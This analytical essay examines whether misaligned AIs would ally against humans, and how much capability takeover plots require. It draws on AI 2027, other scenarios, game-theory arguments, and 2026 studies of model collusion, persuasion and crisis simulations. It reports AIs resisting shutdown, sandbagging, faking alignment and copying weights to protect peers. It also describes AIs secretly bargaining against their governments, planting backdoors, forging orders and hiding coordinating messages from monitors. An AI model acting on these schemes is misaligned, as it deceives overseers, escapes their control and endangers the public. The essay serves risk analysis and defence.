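In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the Americans have an aligned superintelligence, Safer-4, by mid-2028, while China's DeepCent-2 is misaligned and has won Beijing's trust. At a summit in June, American diplomats warn the Chinese about DeepCent-2 and offer to prove their case if they can examine its weights. China's leaders suspect a trick and refuse, but they agree to run tests that Safer-4 designed, using older Chinese models in their own data centres. The tests clear DeepCent-2. The Americans ask how long DeepCent-2 has been in charge of security at those data centres, implying that it could have tampered with the tests, but the discussion ends there.

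In July, DeepCent-2 contacts Safer-4 behind its government's back. It admits, in an easily deniable way, that it doesn't care about China and sees the Chinese population as an annoyance. It wants to accumulate power and computing capacity and do interesting research forever. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, they get most of space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. In exchange for a few percent more of space, DeepCent-2 agrees to let Safer-4 replace the Chinese government with an American puppet state.

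Safer-4 reports the whole discussion to the White House. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a peace treaty, which gives both countries practically everything they want. The treaty is a decoy, and the AI that enforces it, again called Consensus-1, will also enforce the secret bargain. Around 2030, pro-democracy protests spread across China, and the Communist Party's own AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress them. Drones then help carry out a bloodless coup, which the AIs on both sides had planned for years, and elections follow.

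In this ending, the AIs do not unite against humanity. American leaders know about the bargain and profit from it at the expense of the officials who trusted DeepCent-2. In the race ending, DeepCent-2 joins a misaligned AI against everyone, so the same AI can choose different allies. In both endings, it makes a deal with whoever holds power on the other side and can keep a promise. A government that hosts a misaligned AI therefore has reason to fear its human rivals as well as the AI.

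Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the White House could have warned Beijing by telling the truth under a lie detector. They conclude that China would not trust a detector that American AIs had built, and that DeepCent-2 might sabotage a Chinese one. The White House also had little reason to try, because the secret deal suited it.

### Why each partner would be tempted to cheat

According to Veld, each misaligned AI does best by cooperating while that helps it, then betraying its partner once it can seize power alone. Suppose a deal gives an AI a share *s* of everything, while betrayal would win it everything with probability *p* and otherwise leave it with nothing. If it cares only about its expected share, it should betray when *p* is greater than *s*. Two equally strong AIs that split everything evenly have no reason to cheat. If one grows strong enough to win 60% of the time, it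 should either attack or demand a larger share.

The damage from fighting makes deals between AIs more stable. If the stronger AI has a 60% chance of winning a fight that would destroy a quarter of the prize, it can expect only 45% of the original prize by fighting (0.6 × 0.75), so it would do better to keep the half it gets from a deal. This gives the AIs in *AI 2027* one reason to prefer compromise to war.

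At first, neither Agent-4 nor Deep-2 gains by cheating, because neither can take over without the other. This mutual dependence is no longer enough to secure their bargain in December, when Elara-3 joins and the balance of power could shift within months. Elara-3 might become superintelligent and easily defeat the other two, or, less probably, they might develop decisive weapons first.

In both scenarios, the rival AIs jointly build an enforcer for their deal. Veld compares it to a government, which people obey partly because it stops their neighbours from robbing them. Each AI helps to design Consensus-1, so each can check that it will uphold the deal. Consensus-1 then runs on most of the world's AI chips.

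Kokotajlo and colleagues explain why neither country would dare to back out of the treaty halfway through replacing its chips. If each country's computing infrastructure has a strength of 100, a country that cheats before the replacement starts would fight 100 against 100. Once both have replaced 30% of their chips, a country that cheats has 70 left and faces 130, because the new chips in its own data centres are also bound to enforce the treaty. Building a hidden data centre would be risky too, since the country's own infrastructure would track it down.

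The beginning is therefore the dangerous period. In the Compete for Control scenario, the new chips take nearly a year to make, and the treaty could collapse at any time before they arrive. Until then, governments keep about 90% of the world's AI computing power shut down and cut the fast cables between the remaining chips. Intelligence agencies have to keep hidden computing power below 5% of the total, and the United States watches for signs that Agent-4 is making more biological weapons.

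Building an enforcer also requires knowing how to give a superintelligence fixed goals. Kokotajlo and colleagues say this is impossible today but will be easy once researchers can align superintelligent AI. Veld's AIs are fairly, but not entirely, confident that they have done it.

The two scenarios do not support each other much on this point, because Veld took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. Veld had tried one ending without an enforcer and another in which the enforcer protected many nations' interests, and both ran into problems. Veld does not know whether this reflects something about the world or only a lack of imagination. Kokotajlo admits that before reading the draft he had not carefully considered what two misaligned AIs would do in Agent-4 and Deep-1's position.

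### The case for an alliance

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* (Thane Ruthenis, 2023) gives the fullest argument that AIs would unite. Ruthenis imagines several companies with similarly capable AIs, none of which is known to be safe. People hope to control the AIs by having them watch each other, since AIs with different goals have no loyalty to one another.

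Ruthenis thinks using rival AIs to guard each other would fail, and begins with some older arguments. Excellent reasoners should arrive at similar ways of reasoning, so each AI could predict what the others would decide and join a conspiracy without discussing it. AIs might also read each other's code and create a successor, like Consensus-1, whose goals are a weighted mixture of their own. People could not join such a deal because they cannot tell from an AI's code what its goals are. If they could, they would not need rival AIs to guard each other.

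But Ruthenis doesn't think the argument needs such exotic abilities. Ruthenis argues that oligarchs who hate each other still work together to exploit a country's poor because they talk to each other far more than they talk to the poor. In Ruthenis's example, two hostile industrial nations want a tribe's land, and a clever member of the tribe offers to help one nation trap the other. The offer is sensible, but the two nations meet many times before the tribe gets another hearing. They hint at the plot, use it to bargain over other matters, and end up making each other better offers than the tribe could.

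Frequent talks help enemies to find a bargain, but they don't make anyone keep it, so this argument still needs mutual dependence or an enforcer. History also has cases that point the other way. In a discussion with Kokotajlo on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, who later helped to write *AI 2027*, points out that the French once joined forces with Native Americans against the British, although at other times Europeans formed coalitions that excluded Native people. Weak groups can also protect each other because each fears being the next victim, but Alexander worries that humans might be so obviously different from AIs that no AI would feel threatened if humans were removed.

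### Obstacles between AIs with different owners

An AI can read a rival's code only if it can get hold of it, and companies guard their models' weights, especially from competitors. The people who run an AI already have its weights and can test it as often as they like. A technique that let one AI check another's goals would probably help people check both, so if AIs can easily trust each other, people may also find it easier to catch misaligned ones.

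Neither *Compete for Control* nor *AI 2027* shows how two closely watched AIs in competing companies would begin to trust each other. In *Compete for Control*, a theft puts Agent-4 inside DeepCent, where Deep-1 already handles security. In *AI 2027*, each AI has gained great influence over its own government before the two bargain.

Proposing an alliance is also risky. An AI that receives a secret offer cannot be sure that another AI sent it. The offer might be a test from the AI's owners, so the AI might report it to be safe.

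Some rival AIs might also not be misaligned. In the first reply to Ruthenis's essay, a commenter argued that partly aligned AIs would naturally gather around humanity, and that misaligned ones would form a weaker counter-alliance. The commenter compared this to the Second World War, in which shared principles united the democracies, while the Axis powers had little in common and would probably have turned on each other after winning. The commenter counts the Soviet Union as a temporary partner of the Axis, but it later fought beside the democracies in an alliance also formed out of necessity, which broke down soon after victory. The comparison suggests that an alliance between AIs might last long enough to defeat humans even if it fell apart later.

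### The exchange after Buterin's response

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2025) argued in *My response to AI 2027* that good defensive technology could let people survive the attack in the race ending. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the essay with comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, where readers discussed who would supply the defences if every leading AI was on the same side. Abram Demski doubted that more companies would help much, because even hundreds of them would train their AIs with similar methods and data, which might make the AIs alike.

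Lukas Finnveden thought that several misaligned superintelligences, with no aligned one among them, would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. A commenter called GideonF disagreed, arguing that if there were three AIs, one might do better by helping people defeat the other two in exchange for, say, 80% of everything that could ever be reached in space than by joining them for a third. Ruthenis replied that people could not enforce such a deal or check that it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis added that any tools the AI gave them for checking would contain flaws they couldn't find.

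Tom Davidson, who had modelled how quickly AI might transform the economy, asked why AIs would collude with each other "rather than with some human group". A single AI could report all the others. People can make offers openly and back them with laws they mean to keep in place, while an AI's plan to seize power involves breaking promises. Davidson compared this to revolutions, in which the winners often turn on each other once they have destroyed the rule of law. A few people with enough resources might be able to pay an AI to side with them, even if the rest of humanity did not agree to.

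Finnveden favoured offering AIs deals but expected people to handle them badly. Finnveden thought there was a less than 50% chance that people would offer AIs a large share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. People would also struggle to judge which of several very capable AIs was lying. Davidson partly conceded, agreeing that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent enough to pursue useful deals while people might not.

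Whether people could win an AI over with a deal depends heavily on what it wants. Some AIs might gain very little from each extra galaxy once they had a secure data centre and plenty of electricity, so people could satisfy them without giving up much. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would need an enormous offer, which would be a great loss to humanity even if it worked. Finnveden and Davidson agreed on this, and still disagreed mainly about whether people would act in time. Kokotajlo asked Davidson to write a five-page scenario showing how such a deal might happen.

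### Playing AIs off against each other

Alexander described a "model amnesty", in which a government or company promises a reward to any misaligned AI that turns itself in. An AI that likes paperclips might get a million of them, and one that wants to be left alone might get its own data centre. Researchers could then interview the AI, work out where its training went wrong and recall other copies. Kokotajlo mainly worried that people would break the promise, since AIs have no legal rights and a frightened public might demand that the government destroy the AI anyway. He wanted someone important to set up a framework to guarantee the reward.

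An amnesty should work better when the conspiracy is large. Suppose the AIs have a 60% chance of taking over if nobody informs on them, and would divide everything equally. Each AI's expected share is 30% if there are two of them and 6% if there are ten. If people offer an informer a 10% share and have a 70% chance of keeping their word, informing is worth 7%, which is enough to tempt an AI in the group of ten but not one in the pair. An AI in the group of ten also has to worry that one of the other nine will inform first.

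There may be fewer than ten separate parties, however. Kokotajlo told Alexander that he expected between three and ten companies to be able to train the largest models. If an AI's deepest values come from that training, all copies of a company's model would share them and act more like one organism than a million individuals. Alexander asked whether it would be worth deliberately making AIs' values more diverse. Kokotajlo thought it might help a little, but only if a long chain of assumptions held.

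Even copies of one AI can struggle to cooperate if people separate them. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain locks the shared memory through which half a million copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then isolate older versions and ask each one the same questions about its past research. They all claim that the work is too complicated for humans to understand, but tell contradictory lies when asked for details. This helps convince OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4.

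Ruthenis would expect copies to do better. Two criminals who know each other well can invent matching details for an alibi without discussing them, and Ruthenis thinks superintelligent AIs would be much better at this. Agent-4 is less capable than the AIs Ruthenis has in mind, so the two views don't quite conflict. Together they suggest that people should separate and question AIs early, while the AIs still need to talk to agree on a story.

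### How current models behave

Researchers have begun to test whether today's AI models cooperate with each other against instructions. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, presented at the ICML machine learning conference in 2026, tested models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and three Chinese companies. All of them sometimes acted to protect another model, though nobody had given them that goal. They made deliberate mistakes, interfered with shutdown procedures, pretended to be aligned or copied model weights.

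The models took risks to protect a threatened model without any bargain between them, which is a problem for plans that rely on AIs to guard each other. According to Fortune (2026), the University of California researchers suggested that the models may have learned from human data to protect others. They thought there might also be a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity". The difference matters because a general reluctance to cause harm might also protect people, while solidarity would protect only AIs. One way to tell them apart would be to put a person in the threatened model's place and see whether the AI took the same risks.

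In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), some AI agents playing a bluffing game chose to use a private channel that let two of them work together against the rest. Over 31 games, the pairs exchanged 1,869 messages, about 93% of which proposed or directed a strategy. Some agents wrote of "unbreakable" bonds. This is weak evidence about AIs plotting against their owners, because the researchers supplied the channel and the agents colluded against other AI players. It does show that competing agents can join forces.

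*Colosseum* (2026) describes a way to look for collusion among AI agents in practical tasks, such as assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. The researchers compare the agents' messages to each other with how far the group's result falls short of the best possible one, which helps distinguish agents that only talk about colluding from those whose collusion does damage. They found patterns of collusion across leading models.

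Models from different companies differ in how readily they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested them on standard games from economics. In competitive games, the models played close to the theoretical best whichever company had made them, which fits Ruthenis's claim that good reasoners become alike. But four leading Anthropic models cooperated about 70% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. People in comparable experiments cooperate about 37% of the time.

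If two players decide independently and each cooperates 70% of the time, both will cooperate in 49% of games. If one of them instead cooperates 4% of the time, the figure falls to about 3%. Players with similar reasoning ability were not similarly willing to cooperate, so an alliance between AIs from rival companies could fail because of its least cooperative member. These were simple games with little at stake, and an AI that expected to gain a share of the world might choose differently.

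## How much capability the plots assume

An alliance of AIs is dangerous only if its members can carry out the plots, for example by forging an order or winning over a president. The AIs' abilities differ greatly between scenarios, and in some scenarios the AIs are more capable than the plot requires.

### The level of each AI

Clymer rates U3 by how quickly it does hard research tasks compared with human experts. U3 starts out as capable as a top researcher and 10 times faster. It improves its own design until it is 100 times faster, then levels off at about 1,000 times. At that speed, U3 would take about 43 minutes to do a task that takes an expert a month.

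OpenEye's engineers also train U3 to forecast. They have it think for hours about events it has not seen, then train it to reach the same answers immediately. They then train it to predict the result of every machine learning experiment on record. By the time U3 plots its war, it also has access to both governments' communications.

U3 thinks quickly, but it still has to wait for people and experiments. The CIA takes several weeks to believe in the invasion of Taiwan, and some of U3's biology experiments take days. Its speed mostly gives it more time to prepare between human actions. While one of its engineers is typing, U3 has the equivalent of a minute between keystrokes to think about how to earn that person's trust.

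In *AI 2027*, a single copy of Agent-4 working at human speed is already better at AI research than any person. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed. Multiplied out, that is 15 million top researchers, but they speed up progress in algorithms only about 50-fold because they have to wait for chips to run experiments on. Kokotajlo and colleagues also describe Agent-4 as able to replace 200 top human experts for a month and do 95% of their tasks faster or more cheaply. They think an AI this good could probably find flaws that would give it control of some of the servers it runs on.

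The AI Futures Project's Compete for Control scenario gives Agent-4 a wider range of skills. It far outperforms top experts at hacking and biology and is superhuman at prediction. It foresees that OpenBrain may catch it and prepares its escape before anyone orders a shutdown.

Agent-5 is stronger still. One copy is twice as far beyond the best human genius at AI research as that genius is beyond a typical OpenBrain scientist, and 400,000 copies share a memory. By mid-2028 they think about 200 times faster than people, which gives them a century of thinking time in six months. Even then, Kokotajlo and colleagues have some people remain better at a few niche skills for a short time, because Agent-5 has had only months of experience in most professions.

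Shulman doesn't specify how capable his AIs are, but in the interview with Patel he suggested assuming that an AI is at least as good at human power politics as effective human politicians, which he called "a lower bound". He then added advantages that no politician has, such as far more data about the other side and secrets stolen by hacking. He also expected an AI to start with actions that take a lot of knowledge and few physical resources, such as hacking and designing pathogens.

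### A typical lobbyist

In *AI 2027*, the superintelligent Agent-5 does ordinary lobbying and office politics. Kokotajlo and colleagues are unsure whether it could type a message that made an ordinary person betray their country, so they leave such scenes out. They add that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

This is plausible for the arguments Agent-5 has to win. The Oversight Committee already thinks things are fine, and the generals already fear China. But the comparison covers only politics. The race ending also requires building a fake tool for reading AI thoughts, designing new weapons and managing a network of factories, none of which a typical lobbyist could do.

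Officials also discount a lobbyist's advice because they know the lobbyist works for a client, but they treat Agent-5 as a member of their own staff. A typical lobbyist whom every senior official trusted and who had read all of OpenBrain's email would be very powerful.

Kastner, who helped conceive the Compete for Control scenario, has written another in which power shifts gradually through persuasion instead of a military coup. Kastner imagined Agent-5 as superhuman at politics, but tentatively suggested that the skill of the best human politicians might be enough if the AI were also extremely well informed about what everyone wants and knows.

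Shulman's lower bound may not hold. Companies train their models heavily on code and mathematics, where they can check the answers, so an AI could be the best researcher in the world and still be worse than a good politician at judging a frightened rival. Patel supported Shulman with the example of Lyndon Johnson, who convinced conservative Southern politicians for decades that he was on their side, then did the opposite of what they expected as president. Johnson shows that a person can keep up such a deception, but he did it face to face, over most of a career, with people who had known him for years.

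### What each plot requires

Six abilities recur in the plots. The AI reads private channels, impersonates people, persuades leaders, forecasts reactions, plans in secret for months, and keeps its copies working together. In the table, "handed over" means that people give the AI access to private channels, so it doesn't have to break in.

| Plot | Private channels | Impersonation | Persuading leaders | Forecasting | Secret planning | Coordinating copies |
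|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U3's war between the US and China | essential | essential | minor | essential | essential | useful |
| Agent-5's arms race | handed over | not needed | useful | essential | essential | essential |
| Agent-5's influence in Washington | handed over | not needed | useful | useful | essential | useful |
| Agent-4's offer to lagging countries | useful | useful | essential | useful | useful | essential |
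| Shulman's bargain with a lagging country | useful | useful | essential | useful | useful | useful |

U3's plot requires little persuasion because U3 plants evidence and lets the leaders draw their own conclusions instead of arguing with them. Forecasting is essential to the arms race because the AIs must keep it from turning into a war. Coordination is essential to Agent-4's plot because its copies have to work for rival governments such as India and Pakistan while serving a common plan.

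No ability is essential to all five plots, so no single defence would stop them all. For example, secure military channels would ruin U3's plot but barely affect Agent-4's offer.

### Changing minds in conversation

Of the abilities these plots assume, persuasion has the most evidence. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 UK adults talk by text with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The researchers compared their views with those of people who had no such conversation.

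One of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion by nearly 12 points. The researchers estimated that an AI with the best combination of model, instructions and training would move it by about 16 points, or 26.5 among people who disagreed at first.

A conversation with a model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. This counts slightly against Agent-4's plan, because its letter to foreign leaders is a fixed message until someone answers it.

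Larger models were only modestly more persuasive. The researchers estimated that 10 times more computing power in training would add about 1.6 points, and 100 times more about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. A jump in general intelligence like Agent-5's might therefore bring a much smaller jump in persuasion, unless somebody trained the AI to persuade or it trained itself to.

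Shulman and Kastner both expect an AI to gain a lot from knowing its target. In the experiments, information about the participant, such as age, party and earlier opinions, added less than half a point on average. But an AI that steals a secret, such as evidence of a minister's affair, can use it to threaten the minister, and the experiments did not test threats.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with skilled human persuaders. They covered 18,978 conversations, mostly about ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, 19 professional canvassers and the best performers from a tournament among 1,154 online workers. The top persuaders in each group could win £1,000.

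The debaters, four of them former world champions, chose the policy questions and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more. In the first two experiments, no human persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters for eight hours. The debaters could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

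The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Debaters typed about 54 words every 95 seconds, while the AI sent about 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' writing speed and message length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

U3's enormous speed should help it in a long written exchange, but hardly at all in its call to the warship, which depends on a familiar voice and the right codes. Speed should help Agent-5 most, since officials spend hours a day talking to it.

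When the researchers questioned participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. This fading matters little to an AI that needs a single decision, such as a vote to authorise force, but a great deal to Agent-4, which needs governments to stay on its side. An adviser could renew the effect every day, but Hackenburg and colleagues leave to future work whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

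The AI also changed what people did with money. In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, while canvassers whose firm had raised money for the charity for years raised them by 7 pence. When participants were given a new chance to donate about four and a half months later, the effect was undetectable.

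### From a survey to a president

Changing someone's survey answer is much easier than changing a head of state's mind. The participants had volunteered and risked nothing by changing their minds, whereas a president has advisers who argue back and a career that depends on the decision. The AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that experienced negotiators and politicians might do better against AI than the people they tested.

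Suppose six members of a ten-person committee want to shut an AI down and four do not, so the AI needs to change two minds. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of people who opposed a position came to support it after talking with an AI, compared with roughly 30% for human persuaders. If committee members were as easy to convert, and each decided independently, the AI would change at least two of the six minds about 87% of the time, and a skilled human would do so about 58% of the time. If they were a tenth as likely to change their minds, the figures would be about 3% and 1%. We can't tell from the experiments which pair is closer to the truth.

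The participants also had no intelligence service to check facts for them. In the 2025 experiments, a language model that the researchers used as a fact-checker rated 19% of the AIs' claims as inaccurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of the claims.

If 19% of an AI's claims were false, an intelligence service that checked ten at random would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.81^10) of finding at least one false claim. An AI that lied once in a hundred claims would pass the same check about 90% of the time.

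A scheming AI might not need to lie much. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent facts, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive. An AI could therefore pick true facts that suit it and lie only about things nobody can check, such as a rival's intentions. The number of claims would also make them hard to check. In 2026 the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, so 100 officials with one conversation a day would hear 3,700 daily. In *AI 2027*, the obvious tool for checking them all is Agent-5, which is itself misaligned.

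### Predicting a rival in a crisis

U3 has to foresee how an officer, a president, Congress and the Chinese leadership will react. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested something similar by having OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

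On every turn, each model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once, and their options formed a ladder from surrender to all-out nuclear war, which Payne scored at 1,000.

In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. The models also used deception. At low stakes, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time, but once the crisis reached nuclear levels it usually went further than it had said it would. Payne thinks Claude deliberately built trust and then exploited it.

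The forecasts failed badly when a deadline approached. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be cover for a real attack, but still forecast that it would hold back.

Agent-4 and its Chinese ally also act under a deadline, because Elara-3 will soon overtake them. Their plan relies on threats from Iran, Russia and China. In Payne's games, threats more often led the opponent to escalate than to give way, and no model made even a symbolic concession. If real leaders behaved like the models, the AIs would have a better chance of provoking the world war they want than they do in the story.

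But no humans played, so the games show how models treat each other. Payne cites a comparison by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. An AI that expected people to act as it would might therefore overestimate how easily it could start a war. U3 makes a similar mistake when it hopes for a full nuclear war and doesn't get one.

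Twenty-one games is also a very small sample, and the scenarios with deadlines differed in other ways from those without. Payne's simulated leaders had no spies, allies or newspapers to help them tell whether a threat was a bluff. A real government could also take a day to think, consult an ally, or telephone the other side.

### A game of alliances

The board game Diplomacy comes closer to divide-and-rule. Seven players represent the European powers before the First World War. Nobody can win alone at the start, so they negotiate alliances, which they often break. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets language models play the full game, including private messages, without special training.

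Each tested model played France in 20 games of Diplomacy against six copies of a small, weaker model. Larger models generally did better. But between 6% and 14% of the models' orders broke the rules, although the software listed every legal move. A secret plot leaves much less room for such mistakes. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.

The researchers also set up a position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded about as often as the best honest or dishonest argument and changed the other players' attitudes more than twice as much.

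The fake command resembles U3's forged order, except that a machine obeyed it. All of Turkey's targets were copies of one small model with no instructions to resist such tricks, so the result is weak evidence about people. It does suggest a weakness in governments that rely on AI advisers, since an outsider might find the adviser easier to deceive than the minister.

In this test Turkey tried only to improve its own standing. U3 and Agent-5 need a different skill, worsening relations between two other parties. Being well liked may have held some models back. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations with its neighbours while its army grew, but its lead over the Chinese model Kimi-K2 was clearer in games where players could not talk. The researchers suspect that o3 was reluctant to take its allies' territory.

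Skill in negotiation may also matter less than it seems. In 2022 Meta's AI Cicero reached human-level play in Diplomacy after special training on human games. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024), cited by Duffy and colleagues, found that Cicero succeeded mainly through better strategy, not better communication.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) used a language model to label the tactics in players' messages, such as reassuring another player about their position. It found that instructions and further training can change how a model negotiates. A model that seems honest in one game may therefore behave differently under other instructions.

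Like the simulated crises, the game gives players no outside source for checking claims. If Turkey says that Italy is planning an attack, Austria has no satellite images to consult. But Austria sees the whole board and finds out at the end of each turn what everyone did, whereas a real government may wait years to learn whether a report was true.

### Hacking, secrecy and copies

Recent cases of AI hacking, such as the 2025 cyberattack that used Claude, make it easier to believe that an AI could break into a government messaging app or an aide's phone. A warship's command channel is probably a much harder target, and U3 must also steal the codes and leave no trace.

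Long-term secret planning is harder to test. In one of Payne's games, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns and then launched a large nuclear attack, which a random accident in the simulation turned into all-out war. The restraint could have been part of a patient plan, or GPT-5.2 may have changed strategy as the deadline approached.

The models in that study also hid their plans only from each other, and Payne could read all 780,000 words of their reasoning. U3 and Agent-4 have to deceive the people who run their computers. Both writers make this easier by assuming that advanced AIs will think in a form that people cannot read. If developers could read U3's reasoning, its plot would be much harder to hide, because it takes months and involves thousands of steps.

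The software in these games also kept a memory for the models. Payne gave them a record of their opponents' earlier moves, and Duffy and colleagues gave each player a private diary. An AI planning against its own developers would need a hidden place to store such notes.

Clymer and Shulman describe how copies of an AI could coordinate. In Clymer's scenario, OpenEye stages fake rebellions to test whether copies of U3 report each other. The copies learn to recognise a real approach because a genuine copy can mention obscure facts from the internet that no human tester would think of. Shulman told Patel that AIs could use encrypted messages, or hide information in public web pages and scientific papers.

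The experiments on collusion show that models sometimes cooperate against instructions, but in one of Payne's games, a copy of Claude threatened another copy with a strategic nuclear strike by the sixth turn. This is weak evidence about Agent-4, because Claude was playing a national leader and had no hidden goal to share with its copy. It does show that copies can fight hard when people give them opposing roles, as India and Pakistan would want their copies of Agent-4 to do.

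### Ability and access

Several plots work only because people have already given the AI an important job. U3 looks after OpenEye's security. It reads every log and code change, watches the security cameras, and closes the holes that foreign spies use. When it wants Israel's intelligence service to have a copy of itself, it stops doing this job and gives the copy to an informant. Agent-4 has a similar role at OpenBrain, and in the Compete for Control scenario it lets the next Chinese theft succeed.

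Agent-4 doesn't need to be able to beat OpenBrain's security, because it runs that security. Giving an AI this job is reasonable if the AI is trustworthy, since Agent-4 is both the company's best hacker and its best defender, and Chinese spies are a real threat.

Agent-5's access is wider still. As a precaution, copies that handle classified information run on separate, extra-secure machines and have special training to keep secrets. But Agent-5 has built loopholes that let those copies pass on anything important. A human spy would need years to reach as many offices and would risk arrest in each one.

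In the spring of 2026, a chatbot with no plan and no stolen codes was behind a false report about a Chinese ship, which shows how much effect an AI can have through access alone.

A capable enough AI can sometimes take access that humans haven't given it. Where governments refuse to let Agent-4 aim their missiles, it breaks into their military software and plants backdoors. This is riskier for Agent-4 than running a system the government assigned to it, because an engineer who finds a backdoor has proof of hostile intent.

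Governments and companies have more control over an AI's access than over its ability. They cannot easily stop a rival's AI from becoming a better hacker, but they can decide whether their own AI handles security, reads cables or briefs the president. Restricting access can weaken their defenses, though. If OpenBrain took Agent-4 off security duty, it would have to rely on the weaker Agent-3 to stop Chinese hackers, who have already stolen one of its models.

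## The Spanish conquests as a precedent

Nobody has seen an AI attempt a takeover, so people who think a modest advantage could be enough for one look for precedents in human history. They rely most on the conquest of Mexico, where about 500 Spaniards landed in 1519 and an empire of several million people fell two years later. Kokotajlo (2020) made this argument in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, five years before *AI 2027* appeared.

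He was answering the common assumption that a conqueror needs more power than everyone else combined. At that point he had read only Wikipedia articles. He warned readers that he was not a historian and that one set of cases proves nothing about AI, even if it is suggestive.

### Three small forces

Kokotajlo compares Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander in the Indian Ocean.

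| | Cortés | Pizarro | Afonso |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Aztec Empire | Inca Empire | ports around the Indian Ocean |
| Years | 1519–1521 | 1532–1572 | 1506–1513 |
| European soldiers | about 500 at first, 1,000 at the final siege | 168 at first | usually about 1,000 |
| Local allies | yes | yes | yes |
| Epidemic among opponents | yes, after he arrived | yes, before he arrived | no |
| Civil war among opponents | revolt of subject cities | yes | no |

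Better technology explains part of their success. The Spaniards brought steel, horses and gunpowder to places that had none of them. But armoured soldiers could still die, and Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did in several battles. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and gone home, even though they would have known the country far better than he did.

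He concludes that the conquerors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because of their experience. The Portuguese had spent more than a century conquering ports around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

Kokotajlo thinks an AI might likewise take over without "god-like" technology, given better software for drones, missile defence, hacking, intelligence and propaganda. It would need only about the same advantage in cunning and experience over its opponents that Cortés had over his. He imagines a war between two groups of humans, one of which has AI advisers, rather than a war between humans and robots. The group with AI advisers wins, and by the end the advisers are the real rulers. Agent-5 gains power over the American government in much the same way, although without a war.

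### The siege of Tenochtitlan

The Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, was an island city of more than 200,000 people. In mid-1520 its inhabitants drove the Spaniards out, killing many of them. The survivors took shelter in Tlaxcala, a rival state to the east, and gathered support for a second attempt to take the city while smallpox spread through the region.

By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops, between 80,000 and 200,000 allied native warriors, 16 cannons and 13 boats for the final assault in May 1521. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors and 400 boats. Either side could have been larger, with the ratio anywhere from nearly four Aztec warriors per attacker to about five attackers for every two Aztec warriors.

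The Spaniards made up at most about 1.2% of their own side. Without allies, each Spaniard would have faced between 80 and 300 warriors. Their weapons could help decide a battle between two large native armies but could not have replaced either army.

In a June 2020 talk, published as *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". Each victory brings in allies for the next battle, so a conqueror doesn't have to beat every rival at once. A force of 500 that doubled with every victory would pass 100,000 after eight. But this assumes that the allies follow the conqueror's orders, and historians have serious doubts about that.

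### How Shulman uses the case

Shulman brought up the conquistadors in the 2023 interview with Patel, crediting an OpenAI employee, presumably Kokotajlo. He said the Spaniards became a "Schelling point" for their allies, meaning an obvious choice that people make because they expect others to make it too. Many groups resented the Aztecs, but none could safely rebel alone. Once the Spaniards had won local battles, these groups could unite behind them.

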